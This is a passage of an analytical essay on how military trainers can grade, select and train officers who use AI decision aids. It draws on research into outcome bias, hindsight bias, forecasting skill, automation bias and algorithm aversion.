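In another experiment, 40 people rated choices between gambles on a scale from −30 to 30. In one case, a man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, and he would learn the gamble's result whichever he chose.

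| His choice | What he learned | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| The gamble | He won $300 | 7.5 |
| The gamble | He won nothing | −6.5 |
| The certain $200 | The gamble would have won nothing | 15.1 |
| The certain $200 | The gamble would have won $300 | 9.3 |

People gave the man less credit for taking the $200 when the gamble would have paid more. An officer who overrides the aid is in a similar position whenever the review shows that the aid's recommendation was right.

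Results also affected whom people would rely on. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students in a class on decision-making to imagine a fellow student drawing cards for both of them, with each winning $20 if a card was red. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In one version, the fellow student drew from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red one. When both draws won, 13 people became more willing to let that student decide for them in future and 1 became less willing. When both draws lost, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

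The loser had made the better decisions. A player who draws from an unknown deck has reason to draw from it again if the card is red and to switch if it is black. An officer could similarly come to rely on an aid after two lucky recommendations, or give up on it after two unlucky ones.

Baron and Hershey's samples were small, but a much larger replication found the same bias. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) showed each of 692 people recruited online one version of the bypass case. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 if the operation succeeded and 0.45 if it failed. When the patient had made the decision, the ratings were 1.76 and 0.90. Failure lowered the rating more when someone had decided for another person, as staff officers usually do.

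Only 44 people in the replication said that they probably or definitely shouldn't take the result into account, and even they rated the successful decision higher. Trainers may therefore have to persuade instructors that a good decision can end badly before asking them to grade decisions without regard to results.

A bad result is sometimes fair evidence of a bad decision because, as Baron and Hershey point out, a judge can infer from it something about what the decision-maker knew. An instructor who doesn't know which reports the officer had read might reasonably suspect after a failure that she had missed one. If the exercise software records what she saw, the instructor can check whether she did.

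### What seemed likely beforehand

The standard experiment on hindsight is in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). Students in Israel read a short account of the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then gave the probability of each of four possible endings. Some read no ending, while others read that one of the four had happened. In one group of students, those who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, and those who read that the British had won gave it 57%.

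Fischhoff repeated this with a riot and two psychotherapy patients. In all 24 comparisons, people who believed an ending had happened gave it a higher probability, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. He then asked other students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and the gap was still 9.2 points. When students guessed the answers of people who hadn't been told the ending, the gap was 8.7 points.

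Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important to students. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who read no ending rated its relevance at 4.3 on a seven-point scale, while those who read that the British won rated it at 5.8. Similarly, an instructor who knows that the enemy crossed the northern bridge may focus on one report of trucks heading north and wonder how the officer could have ignored it.

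In *Hindsight bias*, Fischhoff traces his interest in the subject partly to Roberta Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor, which showed how people blamed the naval commander, Admiral Kimmel, for missing warning signals that had been hard to distinguish from noise before the attack.

FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's experiment and two failures. In the successful one, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), Chen, Kwan and colleagues repeated the version in which people try to ignore the ending, and found an effect of 0.6 standard deviations among 890 participants. Seda and colleagues, whose 2025 attempt failed, concluded that the original experiment doesn't replicate well. Trainers should therefore trust the direction of the bias more than Fischhoff's exact figures.

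People also misremember their own forecasts. Fischhoff describes a study he ran with Ruth Beyth, in which people estimated the chances of events before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Between two weeks and six months afterwards, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered their estimates as higher than they were for events they believed had happened, and lower for events that hadn't.

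Some of this may be a side effect of learning. In *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating*, Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025) followed up an experiment in which people estimated values and later learned some of the correct ones. People's memories of their earlier estimates moved towards the correct values even when they had learned only the values of similar items. Their estimates for new items also improved. An officer who learns a lot about an aid during an exercise may therefore misremember what she first thought of it, even on questions whose answers she never saw.

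### How officers judge other officers

Military officers show outcome bias too. Lipshitz (1989), in *Either a medal or a corporal*, gave officers in the Israel Defense Forces four versions of one military case. The decision-maker either obeyed his orders or disobeyed them to do what the situation called for, and each decision succeeded in one version and failed in another. Officers considered the successful decisions better justified, believed that better thinking had produced them, and had a higher opinion of the person who made them.

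The officers' views also depended on what they expected of someone in that role. These expectations combined with the result to influence how much they would reward or punish him. In a later study of six versions of two military cases, *Hindsight wisdom outcome knowledge and the evaluation of decisions* (1995), Lipshitz and Barak found that failure affected officers' judgments more than success did. If instructors react the same way, officers will lose more credit for unlucky decisions than they gain from lucky ones.

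Under the law of war, investigators judging a commander's decision may consider only what the commander knew at the time, whatever the result (Furze, 2019, *How do you judge tough military decisions?*). In 2009, German officers in Afghanistan called in an American air strike on two fuel trucks that the Taliban had stolen. Up to 142 people died, most of them civilians. Prosecutors cleared the officers because they hadn't known that civilians were there.

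The strike inspired one of three scenarios that Broude and Levy (2019) used in *Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law*. Some participants read that civilians had died, and others read that none had. Participants included students in Melbourne, Israeli students with and without combat experience, and Australian officers. All four groups were more likely to call an attack unlawful if they read that civilians had died. The Israeli students with combat experience showed the least bias, and the Australian officers also showed relatively little.

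Broude and Levy conclude that operational experience may make people less prone to the bias. But people with combat experience may also differ from others in other ways, so the experience itself may not be the cause. The finding is still a modest reason to prefer instructors who have made such decisions themselves, provided they also record their grades in a way that limits the remaining bias.

### Where the biases enter a review

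Even if the instructor understands the 80% threshold, he could grade the officer's override wrongly, because he already knows the aid was right when he estimates what she should have believed. The evidence supported a 75% chance that the aid was right, or odds of 3 to 1. Her override would look like a mistake if hindsight raised his estimate above 4 to 1, which means multiplying the odds by more than 1.33. Fischhoff's results correspond to multiplying the odds by between 1.2 and 3.5. The effect was larger for unlikely endings, so it might be near the bottom of that range here, but it could still be large enough to reverse the grade.

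The officer's memory could mislead her in the same direction. If she remembers being 85% sure that the aid was right, she'll think she acted against her own judgment. She may then try to correct a habit she doesn't have, that of ignoring good advice.

Asking for her estimates only after she knows the results would also spoil her calibration record. Suppose she had given every recommendation a 75% chance of being right, and 75% of them were right. Her Brier score would be 0.19. If she later remembers each estimate as 10 points closer to the result, she'll report 85% when the aid was right and 65% when it was wrong. Her score improves to 0.12, and she appears able to tell the aid's good recommendations from its bad ones, although she had given them all the same probability.

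People can also infer too much about the AI from a single result. Suppose the officer's 75% came from a test in which the aid was right on 30 of 40 similar questions. If she overrides it and it turns out to be right, its record becomes 31 of 41, or just under 76%. It would have to be right ten times in a row to reach 80%, so one failed override is no reason to start accepting its advice. A successful override would also change little, lowering the aid's record only to 30 of 41, or 73%. Aiyer and colleagues cite research on basketball coaches, who were more likely to change their strategy after a loss even when it was so narrow that it gave them almost no information.

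Giving an exercise a stated rule, such as "accept only above 80%", may make trainees less likely to copy someone else's decision just because it worked. In Lipshitz and Barak's study, officers read about another person's decision and its result, then said what they would do themselves. The result influenced their answers more when the norms for such a decision conflicted than when the norms were clear.

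### Blame for following or overriding the aid

Reactions in Lipshitz's experiment suggest that blame would depend on what a headquarters expects, although the officers in it were not judging anyone's use of AI. Overriding the aid and being wrong may look like failed disobedience if officers are expected to use its recommendations unless they have a compelling objection, while accepting bad advice may look like negligence if they are expected to check everything.

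Officers would also adapt to the blame they expect. Inbar Levy told Furze that people who know they'll be judged in hindsight act more cautiously, and she worries that commanders may become afraid to take justified risks. Accepting an AI aid's advice may be the cautious choice for an officer's career, as Hay suggested about commanders. In the example, accepting the advice would usually make the officer look right, but it would do a third more harm on average.

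Trainers could avoid rewarding this by holding officers accountable for how they decided (process accountability) instead of for what happened (outcome accountability). An instructor would ask whether an officer had checked the aid's sources, estimated the chance that the aid was right and considered the harm from each kind of mistake.

However, officers can meet the requirements of process accountability by filling in the form to fit a decision they have already made. One who wants to override could write "79%", and one who wants to accept could write "81%". The Brier score discourages this only slightly, because an officer who is 90% confident in a recommendation but writes 79% should expect her score to worsen from 0.09 to 0.10. But over a long exercise, her record would show that recommendations she called 79% likely to be right were right about 90% of the time. Instructors would therefore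 still need the outcomes to judge whether her stated reasons were good.

### Recording and grading before the result

Writing down the officer's probability before anyone knows the result taklittle effort and means no one has to recall it later. But it doesn't remove outcome bias from the instructor's grade. The students in Baron and Hershey's study were given all the probabilities and still rated decisions lower when they turned out badly.

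Telling instructors to ignore the result won't do much either. When Fischhoff's students tried to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, the average gap fell only from 10.8 points to 9.2, a drop that was not statistically significant. Baron and Hershey found outcome bias even among people who agreed that it was a mistake.

Changing the order of the review looks more promising. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and colleagues, who found less outcome bias when they drew people's attention to a decision-maker's intentions before asking for a judgment. Before discussing the outcome, an instructor could ask the officer what she was trying to achieve and why she overrode the aid.

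A surer method is to have someone grade the decision without knowing the result. The grader would see the reports the officer had, the aid's recommendation, and the officer's probability and reasons. This removes outcome bias from the grade, because a result can't influence someone who doesn't know it, but trainers would need an experiment to find out whether officers make better decisions after getting such grades. The instructor who ran the exercise usually learns the result, so he would have to submit his grade before it came in or leave the grading to a colleague elsewhere.

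Blind graders could still disagree with one another. In *Unreliable protection* (2020), military officers and legal experts judged whether attacks would do too much harm to civilians. Both groups understood the legal principle, but the members of each group still disagreed too much with one another. Trainers could have two people grade the same sample of decisions to see how much an officer's grade depends on the grader.

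### Grading against the odds

Graders are less likely to disagree if trainers set the odds and the harms in advance. For the override at the start, trainers would record that the aid is right on 75% of such questions, that wrongly accepting its advice does four units of harm, and that wrongly overriding it does one. Accepting then has an expected harm of 1 unit and overriding has an expected harm of 0.75. The officer gets credit for reducing expected harm by 0.25 units, whether or not the aid turns out to be right.

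This works only if the trainers have the odds right. If the aid is actually right on 85% of these questions, accepting its advice does 0.6 units of harm on average and overriding it does 0.85, so the instructor would be praising the worse choice. The instructor can't discover this error from one decision. Baron and Hershey accept that people can properly revise their beliefs about the odds from the results of a series of similar decisions, which is a good argument for giving feedback in batches.

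The table shows how often each policy would do less harm than the other in a batch of decisions like the officer's, if the aid really is right 75% of the time. In the remaining batches, the two policies do equal harm.

| Decisions in the batch | Overriding does less harm | Accepting does less harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 75% |
| 5 | 37% | 24% |
| 20 | 59% | 23% |
| 100 | 85% | 10% |

With 20 decisions, the wrong policy still produces better results almost a quarter of the time. Few officers will make 100 similar decisions in one exercise, so trainers would have to combine results from a whole class or several exercises. They would also have to add up the harm. If they only counted correct decisions, a bigger batch would make an officer who overrode every time look more clearly wrong.

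Giving feedback in batches also conflicts with the prompt feedback that Li and Steyvers' participants learned from. Trainers could keep prompt feedback for simple tasks such as identifying vehicles, where officers need to learn how often the aid is right, and tell officers that a single result isn't a grade of their decision. When one kind of mistake would do more harm than another, trainers could immediately grade each decision by whether it suited the odds, and save the results for a later review of whether those odds were right.

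## Selecting people who rely on AI well, or training them

Some officers will judge better than others when to rely on AI, however good the trainers' scoring is. An army could give the jobs that involve AI aids to those who judge best, instead of trying to improve everyone. The Good Judgment Project tried both approaches in its tournaments. It gave some volunteers a short course and put its most accurate forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into teams of their own.

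### Why superforecasters stayed ahead

After the first year, Mellers and colleagues put the top 2% of forecasters, 60 people, into five teams of 12. These "superforecasters" kept their full lead the next year, even though top performers' leads tend to shrink because they usually owe something to luck as well as skill (regression to the mean). The table gives average Brier scores in the second year, on the project's scale of 0 to 2, for forecasts made at different stages of a question.

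| Second-year group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. Across all forecasters, accuracy in one year had a correlation of 0.65 with accuracy in the next. People who were accurate on one region or type of question also tended to be accurate on others, so forecasting skill seems to be fairly general.

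A correlation of 0.65 is high, but it implies that ability accounts for only roughly two-thirds of the superforecasters' second-year lead. Something that changed in the second year accounts for the rest. If skill follows a bell curve, the top 2% average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.65, they should average about 1.6 above it the following year, and only about 27% of them should make the top 2% again.

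Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* notes that members of the elite teams were more likely than other forecasters to share news and question their teammates. They also made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. Mellers (2015) concludes in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". But Mellers and colleagues report no group of top forecasters who stayed outside the elite teams, so nobody can check how much ability and the elite teams each contributed. An army that picked its best officers and scattered them among ordinary headquarters might benefit from their ability but miss the benefit of having them work together.

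### Finding good forecasters in 17 minutes

The project needed a year of forecasts to identify its best people. Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, looked for a quicker way. They gave 170 people recruited on Facebook a set of reasoning and number tests, then asked them to forecast 15 quantities, such as economic figures. The full set took about 103 minutes, and scores on it correlated at 0.70 with forecasting accuracy. A 17-minute selection of the tests did nearly as well, at 0.61. In a second study with 1,194 people and 36 questions, the correlation for the full set was 0.67.

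One kind of test, which takes only a few minutes, did surprisingly well by itself, with a correlation above 0.5. It measures denominator neglect, the tendency to look at the number of winning tickets and ignore the total. Someone with this tendency might prefer 8 chances in 100 to 1 chance in 10.

These tests would probably predict less among officers, because an army has already selected them for education and ability, so their scores would vary less than those of people recruited on Facebook. If the spread of scores were 60% as wide, a correlation of 0.67 would fall to just under 0.5. Nobody has shown that the tests, which predict forecasting, also predict who will use an AI aid well. The closest evidence, from experiments by Jones and colleagues, is weak. People who enjoyed effortful thinking, a trait also common among good forecasters, resisted the model's arguments only slightly better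 than others.

Trainers could also borrow a method from *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, in which people predict what other forecasters will say. Scoring these predictions identifies good forecasters almost as well as scoring forecasts against outcomes, and it can be done before the outcomes are known. This works because the average forecast of a large group is usually fairly accurate. But if most officers trust an aid too much, the method would give high scores to officers who expect that mistake and perhaps share it.

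### How much selection can gain

Suppose an army tests its officers and picks the top 10%. On a bell curve, that group's average test score is 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. To find how far above average they will be in later work, multiply by the correlation between the test and that work:

$$\text{expected lead} = r \times 1.75$$

| Correlation with later performance | 0.65 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
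| Average lead of those selected (standard deviations) | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Selected officers who belong in the top 10% | 43% | 22% |
| Selected officers who are below average | 8% | 29% |

The average selected officer would do better than about 87% of all officers at 0.65, and better than about 70% at 0.3. At 0.3, nearly a third of the selected officers would do worse than the average officer the army passed over.

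A short test of reliance decisions would probably have a reliability closer to 0.3. A tournament forecaster's yearly score covered dozens of questions, while an officer who answers 50 questions with an AI aid might disagree with it on only 12. Suppose officers choose correctly in 70% of disagreements on average, and their true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points. With 12 disagreements, chance adds a standard deviation of about 13 points, so only about 37% of the variance in scores reflects skill. The correlation between an officer's score and her true skill is the square root of that, or 0.61.

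The test also has to predict how she will do with different questions and perhaps a different aid. If skill on the test correlates at 0.5 with skill in a headquarters, which is only a guess, then test scores correlate with skill in a headquarters at 0.61 × 0.5, or about 0.3. A test with 250 disagreements would raise that only to 0.48. Beyond that length, the army would learn more by making the test resemble the work than by making it longer.

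Nobody knows whether relying on AI well is a general skill, as forecasting seems to be. If an officer does well mainly because she has learned where one aid fails, her advantage could disappear when the developer replaces that aid. Trainers could find out by testing officers with two unrelated aids and checking whether the same people do well with both.

### Cadets at West Point

People in the military may use AI advice better than others because of selection, meaning they were already better at it when they joined, or because of training, meaning they improved during their military education. The best-known comparison can't separate these explanations.

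*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. Everyone had a few seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers had chosen at random whether the advice was right or wrong.

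| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the experiment | 2022 | 2025 |
| Where they came from | Nine countries | West Point |
| Men | 43% | 72% |
| Score on AI knowledge (0 to 1) | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Correct in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Did not switch to the AI's right answer | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The last two rows cover the easier rounds, where people could see enough to check the AI's answer. Kahn and colleagues call the first of these errors automation bias and the second algorithm aversion. They also looked only at rounds where the AI was wrong and adjusted for practice accuracy, age, sex and knowledge of AI. They estimated that the public would switch to the wrong answer 18% of the time and the cadets 8%.

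The aversion figures probably don't measure aversion. The percentages appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the AI was right in about half of these. If so, people "rejected" roughly nine in ten of its right answers, but many had presumably given the same answer already and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

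The difference in automation bias is more convincing, but it has several possible causes. West Point may admit people who are harder to mislead. It also gives them military training, which may teach them to check what they see, and teaches them about AI. Knowledge of AI didn't predict who switched once the researchers accounted for which group each person was in, which is modest evidence against that last explanation. The groups also differed in nationality, and ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys. Members of the public did little better than guessing in practice, so many may have been unsure of their own answers.

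Cadets paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was said to be. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described it as extensively tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. These rates are uncertain, because the paper gives the cadets' overall switching rate as 6.5% in one place and 14% in another. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as good calibration. Relying more on a better-tested adviser would be sensible in a headquarters, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

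Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates the evidence, since the researchers didn't train anyone. Michael Horowitz told the outlet that the result suggests training could work, but that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". To find out what causes the difference, the Army could test cadets in their first week and again before they graduate, and test applicants it narrowly rejected at the same times. If new cadets already did much better than the rejected applicants, who would also have no military education, admission would be the more likely explanation. Education would be more likely if cadets improved over the four years and the rejected applicants didn't.

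### Soldiers who trusted people more than the AI

Hay worries that soldiers will accept whatever an AI recommends, but a larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), found the opposite tendency. It tested a replica of a real AI system for choosing military targets. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

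*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study that Shereshevsky ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, and the gap was especially large when a strike would do a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants saw more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias.

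This aversion may be reasonable. The findings cover whether people approved a strike but not whether the target was genuine, so they can't show that participants relied on the AI too little. Suppose an officer thinks human analysts are right 90% of the time and the AI 85% of the time. If a wrong strike is as harmful as a missed one, she should approve any strike she thinks is more than 50% likely to be right, so she approves both recommendations. If a wrong strike is seven times as harmful, her threshold rises to 87.5%, and she approves only the human one. A small difference in trust can therefore produce a large gap in approvals when many civilians are at risk. Whether she is right depends on how accurate the AI and the analysts really are.

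The West Point experiment also compared AI with human advisers and found no such aversion. Cadets and the public both switched slightly more often for the AI than for the human analyst, though neither difference was statistically significant. But the same person might trust an AI with only one of two tasks as different as identifying an aircraft in a quick exercise and approving a strike that may kill civilians. Real operations can also involve a heavier workload. Shereshevsky gives the example of an AI that produces fifty targets a day, when a human-led process might find a hundred in a year. An officer who has to review fifty targets by evening may check each one less carefully than a participant in an experiment would.

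An army therefore can't assume that all its officers need to become more sceptical. Trainers should score each officer's decisions on the kind of task she will do, and use the results to choose her training. An officer who accepts too many wrong recommendations could practise on cases with planted errors. An officer who overrides too many right ones could practise with the aid at its normal error rate and get feedback on how often her overrides were mistaken.

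Some officers may simply ignore the aid. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* reports on realistic simulations, which suggest that people don't always take an AI aid's data into account. Before concluding that an officer distrusted a recommendation, trainers should record whether she opened it.

The Israeli result also suggests that showing officers the information behind a recommendation could help, without any selection or training. But the used-car experiment showed that a fuller display can lead people to follow more wrong advice as well as more right advice.

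### When to select and when to train

Selection works only if people differ in a lasting way that a test can measure, and if the army can choose who does the job. Training works if it improves most people who take it. Not everyone learns from feedback, as Li and Steyvers found when they reversed the meaning of an AI's confidence.

The number of people who will use the aid also matters. Suppose a division has 100 officers, and training would raise each one's skill by 0.2 standard deviations. If only ten of them will use the aid, choosing the top ten on a test that has a correlation of 0.3 with skill raises the average skill of those using it by 0.5 standard deviations, more than training would. If all 100 will use it, selection within the division achieves nothing, because every officer still has to do the job. Exchanging weaker officers for better ones from another division would raise the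 average skill in this division but lower it in the other.

The army can also combine selection and training. In the tournaments, the short course helped people of different cognitive ability about equally after the first year. If the same is true here, the ten selected officers would gain about 0.7 in total. The army could train everyone first, then use their practice scores to choose people for the most sensitive jobs. Practice would give it many more decisions to judge them by than a short test, though officers who knew their scores would be used this way might try to protect them.

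### Screening out the weakest

Merkle and colleagues found that their tests gave more information about weak forecasters than about strong ones. An army might therefore find it easier to identify officers who shouldn't work alone with an AI aid than to identify the best ones.

Removing the bottom 10% of officers raises the average of those who remain only slightly, by 0.13 standard deviations with a correlation of 0.65 and by 0.06 with a correlation of 0.3. The case for screening depends on whether the weakest officers cause a disproportionate share of the harm, for example by accepting nearly all AI advice when a wrong acceptance could be disastrous.

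Screening would also be unfair to many of the people it removed. With a correlation of 0.3, if an army removed ten officers out of 100, only about two would be among the ten weakest, and about three would be better than average. A correlation this weak is a poor basis for ending someone's career in headquarters, but it is good enough for assigning an extra afternoon of practice, since an officer who didn't need it loses only a few hours.

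### Who may override the aid

An army could also use measured skill to decide who may override an aid. If an officer's overrides are usually wrong, her unit might do better if she had to accept the aid's advice.

The main objection is that a commander is responsible for what her unit does. If she isn't allowed to reject a recommendation to strike, the recommendation in effect becomes the decision, but she may still take the blame. Kahn and colleagues note that the United States and other countries have policies to ensure human oversight of the use of force. A commander who doubts a target but has no authority to refuse it provides very little oversight. Her record may also be too short or out of date to justify taking away that authority.

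A safer rule would let anyone stop a strike, but would use officers' records to decide who needs a second opinion before going ahead. A colleague would have to confirm each target for an officer who has often accepted wrong identifications, and for any officer who wants to fire at something the aid has labelled a decoy. This takes time, and real threats could escape while the officers confer, so the army would have to weigh that harm when it set the rule.

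Commanders could also use the records without giving up any authority. Mellers and colleagues explain that the Good Judgment Project gave more weight to forecasters with better records when it combined their forecasts. Similarly, a colonel whose captain objects to the aid's supply estimate could look up how often the captain has been right in past disagreements about supply, then make the decision herself. But her own decisions would need to be scored too, or she couldn't tell whether her judgment of the aid deserves more weight than the captain's.
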